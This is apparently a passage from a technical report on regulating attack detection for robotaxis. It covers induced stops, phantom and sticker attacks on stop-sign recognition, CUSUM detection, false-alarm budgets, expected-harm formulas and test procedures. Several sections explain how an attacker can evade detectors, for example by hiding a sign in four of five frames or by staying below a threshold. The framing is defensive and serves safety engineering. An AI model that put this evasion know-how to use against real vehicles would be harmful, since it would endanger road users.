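People usually respond to worries about induced stops by pointing out that anyone can stop a human driver by standing in the road. This is convincing for a single car, because standing in the road is free, requires no knowledge of detectors and works on every driver who is paying attention. A drafter who rejected detection because someone might use it to stop one taxi would have the same reason to reject brakes.

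The comparison weakens when you consider how long the person has to stay, how many vehicles stop and what a human driver would do next.

| Method | Must the attacker be present? | Vehicles that stop | Effect on a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the road | Yes, and at some risk | All traffic, until the person leaves | Stops, then complains or calls the police |
| Cone on the bonnet | For a moment, at each car | One per cone | Gets out and removes it |
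| False lidar obstacle | Yes, with equipment | Probably one at a time | None |
| Harmless objects at the roadside | Only to place them | Every vehicle with the same weakness | None, or a slightly wider berth |
| Phantom sign in an advertisement | No | Every vehicle whose camera accepts it | Probably none |

Attackers who are present risk being identified. In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues attributed the absence of sensor attacks outside research to this risk. The man in Denver fits their explanation, since the police could describe his beard and ponytail. An advertisement printed weeks earlier or a box left by the kerb carries much less risk of identification, and a projected phantom leaves no physical trace.

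A fake "road closed" sign or a row of cones left across a lane would stop most human drivers too. But drivers differ, and sooner or later one gets out, moves a cone and drives on. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so an object that stops one taxi will probably stop the next.

A fair test for a requirement is therefore to compare the taxi with a careful human driver in the same place. If the human would also stop, the attacker has gained nothing from the taxi's automation. A rule should limit stops at things a human would drive past, and the extra time a taxi needs to start moving again.

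### Why one object can stop many vehicles

Suppose someone leaves an object beside a single-lane street, and each of the fleet's taxis stops there for two minutes until an operator clears it to proceed. As in the earlier example of a blocked lane, 10 vehicles arrive per minute and 30 per minute can pass once the lane is clear. During the stop, 20 vehicles queue. The queue then shrinks by 20 vehicles a minute, so it takes one more minute to dissolve, and each taxi disrupts traffic for a total of three minutes.

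If 20 taxis pass per hour, one comes every three minutes on average, and the queue from each stop clears just before the next taxi stops. If more than 20 pass per hour, the queue keeps growing for as long as the object is there. On a street with 600 vehicles an hour, that threshold is one taxi in every 30 vehicles.

A person standing in the road would cause a worse jam, but only while standing there. The object requires no further effort once it is in place, and one on the back of a bus could affect taxis all along its route. In this example, cutting the stop from two minutes to 10 seconds helps far more than making the detector slightly harder to set off.

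### Graded responses

An attacker gains less from a taxi that slows down at a doubtful object than from one that stops. Driving the last 60 m before a sign at 30 instead of 50 km/h takes about three seconds longer. Wan and colleagues suggest smaller safety margins at lower speeds, because a slow car can safely pass closer to an object. A car that slows to walking pace and squeezes past two boxes would delay traffic but not block it.

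The price is that the taxi keeps moving during real attacks. Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, simulated a related choice. Automated cars on a street with traffic lights relied on radio messages to know when a light was red, and an attacker parked at one junction flooded the channel with junk messages. After half a second without a valid message and a one-second handover, a car fell back in one of two ways:

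- If it kept driving on its own sensors, cars ran red lights 1.7 times as often as without the attack.
- If it braked at 3 m/s² and waited before the stop line until messages returned, the increase was not statistically significant.

Stopping was safer, but it let a single transmitter hold up every automated car that lost the signal. The attack blocked messages, not perception, and the simulated cars could not recognise a red light by camera, so a real taxi should do better when it keeps driving. A drafter should still allow the milder response only where the taxi has another source for what it may have missed, such as the map at a mapped junction.

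### Confirmation by a second check

A projected sign has no depth, so a lidar detects no plate where the camera reports one. If the taxi requires both sensors to agree before it stops, most phantoms will not stop it. Cao and colleagues point out that combining sensors makes an attack considerably harder, but works as a defence only if most of the sensors function correctly.

Requiring checks to agree also means missing more attacks. Suppose a taxi has two independent checks. Each misses 5 per cent of real attacks, and an attacker who tries to set one off succeeds half the time.

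| The taxi raises an alarm if | Attacks missed | Successful attempts to cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One check on its own responds | 5% | 50% |
| Either of two checks responds | 0.25% | 75% |
| Both checks respond | 9.75% | 25% |

Neither way of combining the checks improves both columns, but the taxi can instead slow down if either check responds and stop only if both do. An attacker then causes a stop in 25 per cent of attempts, and the taxi fails to respond to only 0.25 per cent of real attacks. In another 9.5 per cent of real attacks, it slows down but does not stop. These figures are illustrative, and the checks will not be fully independent if one object can disturb both.

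The experiment by Hallyburton and Pajic shows a limit to this defence. The loss of lidar data led to an emergency stop even though the cameras still worked. If the fallback rules require a stop when a single sensor fails, an attacker needs to disable only that sensor.

The taxi can also check whether an object looks real. The January 2020 version of *Phantom of the ADAS* describes a model that assesses an object's context, surface and reflected light. Its AUC is 0.99, meaning that it rates a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real object 99 per cent of the time. If the model mistakes a real sign for a phantom, the taxi ignores the sign. An attacker could try to cause this error by making a real stop sign look like a phantom, which would bring back the attack that the requirement was meant to prevent.

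Making the detector less sensitive also reduces protection. Xiang and Mittal could adjust how strongly part of an image had to resemble an object before DetectorGuard took it into account. Raising this threshold reduced false alarms but left fewer objects with guaranteed protection. They chose a setting that gave false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of images in one collection of photographs. On driving scenes, the guarantee then covered at best about 32 per cent of objects when the patch was far from the object and 2.1 per cent when it was on top of it, so little protection is left to lose.

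### Sharing suspect locations

If the fleet stores an operator's answer for later taxis, the street with 20 taxis an hour has one stop instead of 20. The fleet could also warn taxis to slow down or change lanes before they reach the object.

However, an attacker could exploit the shared list by putting a harmless sticker on a sign, waiting until an operator approves the sign, and then replacing the sticker with one that hides the sign. All the taxis would still trust the earlier approval. Each entry should therefore include a picture of the sign as the operator saw it, and expire when the sign's appearance changes. A taxi must compare that picture with its own camera's view, and dirt or evening light will cause some entries to expire even though nobody has tampered with the sign.

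False warnings can stop traffic where there is no object. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) describes a malicious car that sends a fake message about a closed lane to a roadside unit and to the car behind it. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) examines how data about non-existent vehicles can overload a roadside unit and delay the genuine messages it relays. A fleet that accepts only authenticated reports from its own taxis avoids most of these attacks, but a report can still be wrong if an object has fooled the taxi that sent it. The early version of *Phantom of the ADAS* concludes that communication between vehicles might reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but not eliminate them.

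It makes sense to let a shared warning slow a taxi down, but the taxi should stop only if its own sensors support the warning.

### Limits on repeated stops

An operator would make a serious mistake by capping the number of stops at one location, for example by having taxis ignore alarms there after the third stop within an hour. An attacker could set off three harmless alarms and then hide a stop sign there, knowing that the next taxi would ignore the detector.

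The cap should change what the fleet does without switching off the detector. After the third stop, the operator could send other taxis along a different street and ask the police or the road authority to inspect the site. The attacker can then close a street to the fleet, and the diverted taxis add to traffic elsewhere, but for most streets this is much better than a growing queue. It is worse if the street leads to a hospital or is the only way into a neighbourhood, so the operator needs a list of streets where staff must clear the object at once.

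### Remote confirmation

An operator who sees a cardboard box beside an empty lane will know that the taxi can go, but enough operators must be available. If attackers placed ten objects on streets that each carry 20 taxis an hour, the objects would cause 200 requests an hour. Twenty operators who need a minute per request could answer 1,200, so they would cope easily, but 200 taxis an hour would still stand in traffic for at least a minute each. If the fleet shared the answers, operators would need to handle only about ten requests, one for each object.

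Something has to affect hundreds of taxis at nearly the same time to overload the operators, as the power cut did. A few roadside objects will not affect that many, but attackers could wait for an evening when a big event is already keeping the operators busy.

Operators also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a Waymo got stuck at traffic cones that did not block its road. The car contacted remote staff twice, which made things worse, and a roadside team had to come more than ten minutes after the trouble began. If an operator wrongly clears an altered sign, the taxi ignores an attack it had detected, and a shared list spreads the mistake to the rest of the fleet. For signs that could cause a crash, two operators should agree before the answer applies to other taxis. This doubles the operators' work, but only for the first taxi at each sign.

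### Telling induced stops from false alarms

The limit F on unnecessary stops applies only to ordinary driving, so someone has to decide which stops an attacker caused. A manufacturer has an interest in blaming attackers for its own false alarms. An attack could also be mistaken for a malfunction. Hallyburton and Pajic's emergency stop, for example, could have been blamed on a faulty sensor.

A requirement should therefore count a stop as unnecessary unless the manufacturer can show evidence of an attack, such as a photograph of the altered sign or recordings from several taxis at the same place. The taxi would have to save its raw sensor data from the seconds before each alarm, because phantoms that last less than half a second leave no other evidence. Without that data, every stop caused by such a phantom would count as unnecessary.

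A drafter can limit the consequences of induced stops instead of how many occur. The clause could cap how long a taxi may wait at an object that a careful human driver would pass, and how many taxis may stop for the same object before the fleet responds. Manufacturers can influence both the delay and the number of taxis that stop, however many people try to stop their vehicles.

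## Setting limits for missed attacks, delay and false alarms

The requirement for the example taxi still needs numbers for D (the lowest acceptable detection rate) and F (the highest acceptable number of unnecessary stops). The longest acceptable delay, T, depends on both, because a detector that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms but responds later.

### From readings to hours

The taxi takes 36,000 readings an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per reading means 36 false alarms an hour. Suppose a city accepts one unnecessary stop per 10,000 hours, which is one a day for this fleet. If every alarm causes a stop, the false alarm rate per reading can be at most 1/(10,000 × 36,000), or about 3 in a billion.

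Even an accurate percentage of false flags does not determine how many times a vehicle will stop. *LSRE* (2025) describes a module that flags risky traffic situations. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, filtering over time cut the share of falsely flagged frames from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent, "eliminating nearly all false triggers". At the taxi's rate, 0.98 per cent is still about 350 flagged readings an hour, which could come from one 35-second episode or from 350 separate alarms. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two settings of the same monitor both wrongly rejected 2 per cent of steps in fault-free simulations, but one led to an average of 0.67 fallbacks and the other to 0.33.

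A rule should therefore count events. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats an unbroken run of flagged frames as one alarm, which is false if no hazard occurs during the run or in the next three seconds. The paper's monitors predict collisions, not attacks, but the results show how far such systems are from the city's limit. At one false alarm every two minutes, which is 300,000 times the rate the city would accept, the best monitor warned of only 34 to 54 per cent of collision episodes, depending on the driving system.

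Misses need the same treatment. In simulations reported in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided more collisions as it detected the car ahead in more frames, but only up to about 75 per cent of frames. The length of the longest unbroken gap in detection mattered much more than the share of frames with a detection.

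### Voting over several readings

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require several readings to agree. Suppose each reading has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, independently of the others, and an alarm requires three flags in a row. Any three consecutive readings then have a one in a billion chance of causing a false alarm, which at ten readings a second means about one false alarm per 28,000 hours. Requiring a majority of readings to agree can also reduce misses. If a check flags an attack in 80 per cent of readings, again independently, at least three of every five readings will be flagged 94 per cent of the time.

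These calculations fail when errors are correlated, as they usually are on a road. Low sun that causes a camera error in one reading is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the check still gives 36 false flags an hour, but after each one the next reading has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong too. The flags then come in 3.6 runs an hour, and 81 per cent of the runs last at least three readings, which makes 2.9 false alarms an hour instead of one in 28,000 hours. To reach one per 10,000 hours, the taxi would have to wait for about 100 flags in a row. That would take 10 seconds, but the taxi passes the sign after 4.3 seconds.

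*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a safety argument that connects errors in single frames with crashes, calculating the connection separately for each cause of error. Its example is a vehicle that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent, whereas those caused by the car's reflective surface repeat in every frame.

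An outdated map is even worse because it causes the same error for every taxi that passes. A manufacturer should therefore multiply probabilities to prove a low false alarm rate only if it can show, for each main cause, that the errors do not persist. It can avoid this problem by counting alarms in real driving instead.

### Letting evidence accumulate

A vote treats a barely suspicious reading like a very suspicious one. Sequential detection instead adds up the evidence until it is strong enough. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. After each reading *n*, the detector updates a running total W:

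W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + ℓ(n))

The term ℓ(n) is the logarithm of the ratio of the reading's probability during an attack to its probability in normal driving. In normal driving ℓ(n) is negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. During an attack ℓ(n) is positive on average, so the total climbs until it reaches a threshold and triggers the alarm.

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In one example, Xie and colleagues shift the average of noisy data by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see in a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift after 60 readings. With a threshold of 1, it would respond much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm before the shift.

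When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately

delay in readings = ln(N) / g

where N is the average number of readings between false alarms and g is the average rise in the total per reading during an attack. For the taxi, this gives:

| Average time between false alarms | Delay if g = 1 | Delay if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 100 hours | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 10,000 hours | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
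| 1,000,000 hours | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |

Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of N, making false alarms 10,000 times rarer adds at most a second. A strict limit on unnecessary stops may therefore add less delay than a drafter would expect.

But this is the best case, because the formula assumes independent readings and a known pattern of attack. It also gives an average, so many alarms come later. Low sun can raise the total with every reading, just as an attack would. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) also warns that CUSUM may perform worse when the noise does not follow the assumed distribution.

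Weak attacks may never raise an alarm. A simpler version of CUSUM subtracts a fixed allowance k from each deviation z, adds up the results and raises an alarm when the total exceeds h. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), a paper on clocks misled by fake satellite signals, gives the delay in readings as h/(z − k), rounded down, plus one. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a steady deviation of 1.5 raises an alarm after 0.6 s at the taxi's reading rate, and one of 0.75 after 2.1 s. A steady deviation of 0.5 or less never raises an alarm, because it doesn't exceed the allowance.

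### What an undetected attacker can do

An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, which makes the detection rate zero for every detector and useless for comparing them. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) instead measures how much damage such an attacker can do per unit of time, and plots it against the expected time between false alarms. It computes a new undetected attack for each threshold. The better detector allows less damage for the same expected time between false alarms.

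In a test on a room-sized water treatment plant, an attacker falsified a level sensor to make a tank overflow. When the detector judged each reading separately, the attacker could add an error as large as the threshold every time. CUSUM keeps a running total of the errors and subtracts a small allowance at each step, so once the total had reached the threshold, the attacker could add only that allowance. CUSUM could prevent the overflow at a setting that gave 170 minutes between false alarms. Judging readings separately prevented it only with very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms.

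An interval of 170 minutes may be tolerable in a plant with staff on site, but the taxi fleet would have about 3,500 false alarms a day.

For a vehicle, damage could mean sideways drift. The taxi has 0.8 m on each side in its lane. If someone projecting false lane lines can shift it by 0.1 m a second without an alarm, it reaches the edge of the lane after 8 seconds, or after 2 seconds at 0.4 m a second. A rule on lane attacks could cap the undetected drift per second and require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle meets both the cap and the limit F with the same settings.

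A stop sign is harder to fit into this measure, because the taxi either stops or doesn't. One option is to measure how fast the taxi crosses the stop line under the worst attack that raises no alarm. The taxi's map check raises an alarm when the camera finds no sign in five successive frames. An attacker could use a projector to hide the sign in four of every five frames, so that the count never reaches five. The crossing speed would then depend on whether a single detection of the sign is enough for the taxi to plan a stop. A running total of missed frames that falls only slightly after each detection would catch this attack.

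Loose limits on false alarms also make attacks easier to hide. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes attacks that keep the alarm rate equal to the normal false alarm rate, so defenders can't detect them from the alarm rate.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the taxi meets one attack per million hours, detects 95 per cent of attacks and has one false alarm per 10,000 hours. In a million hours it would average 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. The whole fleet would have a false alarm every day and an attack every 100 days.

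Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small computer network with a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if the detector flags all 20, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records means that only 66 per cent of alarms are real. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, the share falls only to 58 per cent. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, it drops to about 2 per cent. The taxi's figures respond in the same way. Raising its detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent barely changes the share of real alarms, whereas the attack rate and the false alarm rate change it greatly:

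| Attacks | Share of real alarms, with one false alarm per 10,000 hours | Share of real alarms, with one per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 49% | 99% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 9% | 90% |
| 1 per million hours | 0.9% | 49% |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 0.09% | 9% |

Axelsson expected security staff to ignore a system if half its alarms were false. A taxi brakes at each alarm no matter how many earlier ones were false, but a remote operator who has reviewed 100 false alarms in a row may well approve the next picture without looking closely. The company running the fleet could mix in staged alarms with known answers to check whether operators still notice an altered sign.

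The taxi should not ignore alarms just because few of them are real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. The taxi can similarly slow down while it gathers more evidence.

### Expected harm per hour

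Whether 1 real alarm in 100 is good enough depends on how much harm each outcome does. With a detector, the expected harm per hour is

r(1 − d)M + r·d·J + f·U + i·V

The terms cover missed attacks, justified stops, unnecessary stops and induced stops, in that order.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who could supply it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Attacks per hour that would fool the taxi | Police, road authorities and fleet operators | A guess |
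| d | Detection rate | The manufacturer, from tests with adaptive attackers | Measurable, but only for attacks that testers try |
| f | Unnecessary stops per hour | The manufacturer, from driving logs that an authority can inspect | Measurable, given enough driving |
| i | Stops per hour that attackers induce through the detector | Fleet operators, once detectors are in service | A guess |
| M | Average harm of a missed attack | Road safety agencies, from crashes at stop signs | A rough estimate |
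| J, U, V | Average harm of a justified, unnecessary or induced stop | Manufacturers for braking and gaps, cities for traffic | An estimate, weak for mass stoppages |

Without the detector, every attack succeeds and the harm is r·M. The requirement therefore pays if

r·d(M − J) > f·U + i·V

Suppose all stops do the same harm and attackers induce none. With the figures above, stopping on alarms reduces total harm only if a missed attack does more than about 106 times the harm of a stop. This break-even ratio is 1 + f/(r·d), which equals 1 divided by the share of alarms that are real. If attackers also induced one stop per 10,000 hours, the ratio would double to about 210.

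A milder response changes the result as much as a different attack rate does. The next table assumes that slowing down does one-fiftieth as much harm as stopping and prevents just as much harm during an attack.

| Attacks | Break-even if every alarm causes a stop | Break-even if every alarm only slows the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 2 stops | 0.04 stops |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 12 stops | 0.2 stops |
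| 1 per million hours | 106 stops | 2 stops |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 1,050 stops | 21 stops |

If slowing down prevented only half the harm, the figures in the last column would double.

M is an average over all missed attacks, including those at empty junctions. If 1 missed attack in 20 ends in a crash, the crash must be about 2,100 times as bad as a stop for M to reach the break-even of 106. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) use a similar method for ordinary perception errors. They multiply the rate of missed objects by the chance that a miss leads to a collision in the traffic at that moment, do the same for false alarms, and add the results. They suggest taking the traffic data from recordings of real driving.

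The model assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, which is reasonable for fog or a software error. But an attacker can choose a busy junction with poor visibility, so crash statistics from ordinary stop signs probably give too low a value for M.

Oboril and colleagues also give a way to check F without knowing the attack rate. They put the human average at one severe accident per 100,000 hours and suggest that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times better, with one collision per 1 to 10 million hours. If a taxi makes one unnecessary stop per 10,000 hours, the stricter target allows at most 1 in 1,000 of those stops to result in a collision, even if the taxi has no other collisions.

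False alarms seldom mattered in the motorway traffic that Oboril and colleagues studied. At 130 km/h, a false alarm lasting one second could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 m away. That favours braking gently at first and confirming the alarm before braking harder.

### Separate limits for slowing and stopping

Slowdowns and stops should have separate limits on false alarms. A single limit strict enough for stops would make the taxi slow to respond, while one loose enough for slowdowns would let false stops block streets. For industrial control systems, *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) proposes two levels of warning, depending on how soon a hidden attack could cause damage. Salay and colleagues likewise allow a separate bound for each level of severity. The taxi can keep one running total, slowing down when it reaches a lower threshold and stopping when it reaches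 a higher one.

The limit for unnecessary slowdowns can be looser than the limit for unnecessary stops because each slowdown does little harm. If two cars follow the taxi, slowing to 30 km/h delays each of the three vehicles by three seconds. The total of nine seconds is a two-hundredth of the 30 vehicle-minutes of delay that a two-minute stop caused in the earlier example. At one unnecessary slowdown per 100 hours, or 100 a day across the fleet, slowdowns add half as much harm as the unnecessary stops, and the break-even rises from 106 to about 160. One per 100 hours is a better limit than one per 10 hours, which would raise the break-even to about 630.

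Slowing down early also allows a longer T for stopping than the earlier 1.5 s. If the taxi raises a first alarm within 1 s and brakes at 2 m/s² to 30 km/h, it has until 4 s after the attack takes effect to commit to a stop at 4 m/s². This allows for the time the brakes take to build up. If the stop line is 5 m before the sign, the limit falls to about 3.4 s. Based on the CUSUM table, both alarms seem feasible if g is 2, with average delays of 0.8 and 1.0 s. If g is 1, the first alarm would usually be late.

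With these values, the requirement for the taxi reads:

> The attacks are stickers, shadows and projected light that hide a mapped stop sign from the camera or change its label. The attacker may know the detector but cannot falsify the map, the taxi's position or the lidar data. The following limits apply within the ODD. The taxi raises a first alarm within 1 second in at least 99 per cent of cases and slows to 30 km/h, with no more than one unnecessary slowdown per 100 hours. It raises a second alarm within 3.4 seconds in at least 95 per cent of cases and stops before the line, braking at no more than 4 m/s², with no more than one unnecessary stop per 10,000 hours. After stopping, it gives way and drives on if the map confirms the sign and nothing else casts doubt on the camera. Otherwise it waits for an operator, for no more than two minutes at anything a careful human driver would pass.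 No more than two taxis stop for the same harmless object before the fleet responds.

The limits on unnecessary slowdowns and stops must cover every alarm from the detector, including those away from mapped stop signs. If they applied only at mapped signs, where the taxi has to stop anyway, almost any detector would meet them.

The detection rates are choices rather than results of the formula. The first rate can be higher because a false first alarm does little harm. The second rate matches the one used in the calculations. At that rate, the fleet would miss one attack every five or six years if attacks are as rare as assumed. The two-minute wait and the limit of two taxis are guesses that a city should adjust to its streets.

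A drafter can test the package by asking how bad a crash would have to be to justify it. With a break-even of 160 and 1 crash per 20 missed attacks, a crash must be worse than about 3,200 two-minute stops, or 1,600 vehicle-hours of delay. A crash that causes a serious injury surely meets that threshold, but one that only dents a bumper does not. If attacks are ten times rarer, the threshold rises to 16,000 vehicle-hours, and it is much less clear whether the package is justified. These estimates leave out the risk of rear-end crashes and delayed ambulances, so they understate the harm from stopping.

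Since the attack rate is a guess, the limits need a review date. Urbina and colleagues suggest a safeguard that does not depend on that rate, which is to measure the impact of a false response and make sure it never puts the system in an unsafe state. For the taxi, every response must therefore be safe enough to carry out when there is no attack, because about 99 stops in 100 will be false alarms.

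## Testing a vehicle against the requirement

The requirement for the example taxi now has a number in every blank, and an authority has to determine whether a particular vehicle meets it. Testers should work in this order:

1. Fix the attack class and what the attacker knows.
2. Measure how often and how quickly the detector responds to attacks.
3. Measure false alarms in ordinary driving.
4. Test the whole response, from the alarm to a standstill and back to driving.
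5. Try to induce stops.
6. Apply a pass rule that everyone agreed on before the first test.

The software and its thresholds must stay the same throughout testing. Otherwise, a manufacturer could make the detector sensitive for the attacks and insensitive for ordinary driving. Carmakers have pointed to a similar conflict between sensitivity and false alarms in automatic emergency braking. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports that several carmakers expected stricter US braking tests to cause more mistaken braking.

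### Fixing the attacks

The taxi's attack class covers stickers, shadows and projected light on mapped stop signs. Testers have to translate this class into variables, such as the sticker's design, size and position, the light, the weather and the approach speed. For each trial, they should draw every value at random from a stated range. The US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), FMVSS 127, already uses ranges for speed. Its test with a stopped vehicle ahead can be run at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, so a manufacturer gains little by tuning the car for one speed.

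The class includes attackers who know the detector, so the manufacturer should give testers both the detector and the recognition network. This access also saves time, because only attacks that fool the taxi's perception count as trials. Published sticker designs worked in 6.7 per cent of Wang and colleagues' tests on real cars. At that rate, testers using published designs would have to try about 880 attacks to find 59 that work.

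An attack must also work at the right distance. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove towards it from 20 m away. The patch had no effect on an undefended network until the car was 12 m from the sign. It then hid the sign in 78 per cent of frames, including all frames between 8 and 4 m. The example taxi needs 24 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it would already be braking when this patch began to work. A valid trial needs an attack that works from much further away.

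AdROD is a defence that keeps generating new versions of a recognition network, so an attacker cannot prepare for the one in use. The AdROD-I variant runs ten versions on every frame, while AdROD-II runs them only after an object it is tracking disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames. In the outdoor test, the patch succeeded in 2.5 per cent of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8 per cent against AdROD-II. On another vehicle with a different camera, new patches succeeded in 22 to 35 per cent of frames. Testers should therefore use the taxi's own camera rather than accept results from a similar system.

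### Detection and delay

In each trial, the taxi approaches an altered sign and passes if it raises the alarm in time. A late alarm counts as a miss, so one count covers both the detection rate and the delay. If the pass rule allows no misses, the number of trials needed is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(D)

where D is the required detection rate and C the confidence. For 95 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence, this gives 59 trials. A detector with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would get through all 59 without a miss only 4.8 per cent of the time. Showing 99 per cent detection takes 299 trials.

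The same 299 runs can test both of the taxi's alarms. The first must be on time in every run to show 99 per cent. The second needs to show only 95 per cent, so it can be late or missing in up to eight runs.

Testers should randomly mix in an equal number of runs with clean signs to reveal false alarms and provide the starting point for timing the delay. At five minutes each, all 598 runs take about 50 hours.

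The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty-nine runs with one sticker mostly show how the detector responds to that sticker, so each trial should use a new design, and the conditions should vary too.

Even with 59 different designs, the result holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, whereas a real attacker can choose the design that works best. Suppose 3 per cent of all possible designs evade the detector. A random sample of 59 has a 17 per cent chance of containing none of them, so the taxi could pass. An attacker who finds one of these designs can put it on every stop sign in the city, and the detection rate against it will be close to zero.

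### A team that adapts its attacks

A second team should look for such designs, with a fixed budget and a deadline. It changes the attack after each attempt and keeps what works. Its results cannot go into the formula because the attempts are neither random nor independent. If the team finds an attack that works repeatedly, the taxi fails, whatever its score in the random trials. If it finds none, the authority learns that people with that team's knowledge, time and money did not succeed. This is weaker than a guarantee, but it covers attackers that the random trials leave out.

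Wu and colleagues gave their simulated attackers increasing amounts of knowledge. Patches designed against the ordinary network alone fooled AdROD-I in 19.5 per cent of stop-sign images. Attackers who could also use AdROD's generator to produce practice versions fooled it in 25.7 per cent. Those who knew everything except the random numbers used while driving fooled it in 24.5 per cent, so more knowledge did not always produce a better attack.

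Testers also need to check the strength of the attack. Patches optimised against ten practice versions instead of two fooled AdROD-I in only 15 to 18 per cent of images. But they also hid the sign from the undefended network in just 22 to 33 per cent of images, compared with more than 60 per cent for patches optimised against two. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as well as a good defence, so test reports should state how often each attack works with the detector switched off.

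### False alarms in ordinary driving

To show that it meets a limit on rare failures, a vehicle has to drive without a single failure for about three times the average interval the limit allows between them. A limit of one unnecessary stop per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours to test, and a limit of one unnecessary slowdown per 100 hours takes about 300.

The example fleet drives 10,000 hours a day, so it can collect 30,000 hours in three days with the detector running but unable to slow or stop the taxis. The taxis record each alarm that would have caused a slowdown or stop, and reviewers use the recordings to decide whether the alarm was justified. At the maximum allowed rates, they would review about 100 slowdown alarms and one stop alarm each day. A manufacturer with 20 test cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would need 150 days to collect the same hours.

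Three days of testing provide enough hours for the formula but do not cover the year's range of weather and light. A fleet tested only in June will not encounter low winter sun. It would be better to spread 30 days of testing over a year. If unnecessary stops were independent, up to 20 of them in the resulting 300,000 hours would support the same limit at 95 per cent confidence. Clusters of alarms at one place make the estimate less certain, so reviewers should report them separately.

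Running the detector without letting it act also slightly distorts the count of stops. The taxi keeps driving at 50 km/h where it would normally have slowed down and looked again, so some alarms may be recorded as stops that slowing down would have prevented. A smaller trial with the fallback switched on should follow.

AdROD-II shows why the thresholds must not change between tests. When it reacted to a single missing frame, attacks succeeded in 3.3 per cent of frames, but almost every momentary loss of an object activated the defence. Waiting for five missing frames raised the attackers' success to 7.9 per cent. A manufacturer that used the first setting for the attack trials and the second for ordinary driving would report a combination of results that neither setting produces.

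### Existing tests for false braking

Two rules on emergency braking already address unnecessary braking. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (FMVSS 127) sets out track tests, while UN Regulation No. 152 relies more on evidence from the manufacturer.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation No. 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A steel plate lying in the lane, and a 4.5 m gap between two stationary cars, both at 80 km/h | Everyday situations such as a car ahead turning off, a bend with an object beyond it, and a lane change at roadworks |
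| Pass rule | Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking | The manufacturer explains its strategy and provides evidence from simulation, track or road |
| Status in 2026 | Applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 | In force, and already applied to new cars in the EU |

Neither rule limits false braking per hour or includes road signs. The US pass rule would also be too lenient for the taxi's first response. A taxi that braked at 2 m/s² for every steel plate would stay below the threshold and pass.

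The US tests take place on a dry surface, without rain or fog, away from overhead structures and not while driving towards or away from a low sun. These restrictions make the results repeatable but exclude conditions in which false alarms are likely. The section on false braking sets no minimum number of runs, so a car that wrongly brakes at one steel plate in ten would pass a single run 90 per cent of the time.

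A drafter can borrow a fixed braking threshold from the US rule and more realistic traffic from the UN one. The test should also include things that might confuse a sign detector, such as harmless graffiti, an advertisement showing a stop sign, and a sign missing from the map. These scenarios can reveal particular weaknesses quickly, but they cannot replace the 30,000 hours.

The US rule may change before it applies. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless the proposal becomes final. The agency's administrator said the technology had progressed less than expected, while the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*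 reports that a court challenge to the rule was on hold in spring 2026.

### From the alarm to a standstill

A detector can raise its alarm on time and the taxi can still stop in the wrong place, so testers must also measure the complete manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues did this for ordinary stops at an altered stop sign, in a simulator that linked perception to the car's controls. The car began to brake once it had recognised the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. They distinguished three outcomes:

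- In a safe stop, the car halts entirely before the stop line.
- In a marginal stop, it halts on the line or slightly beyond it.
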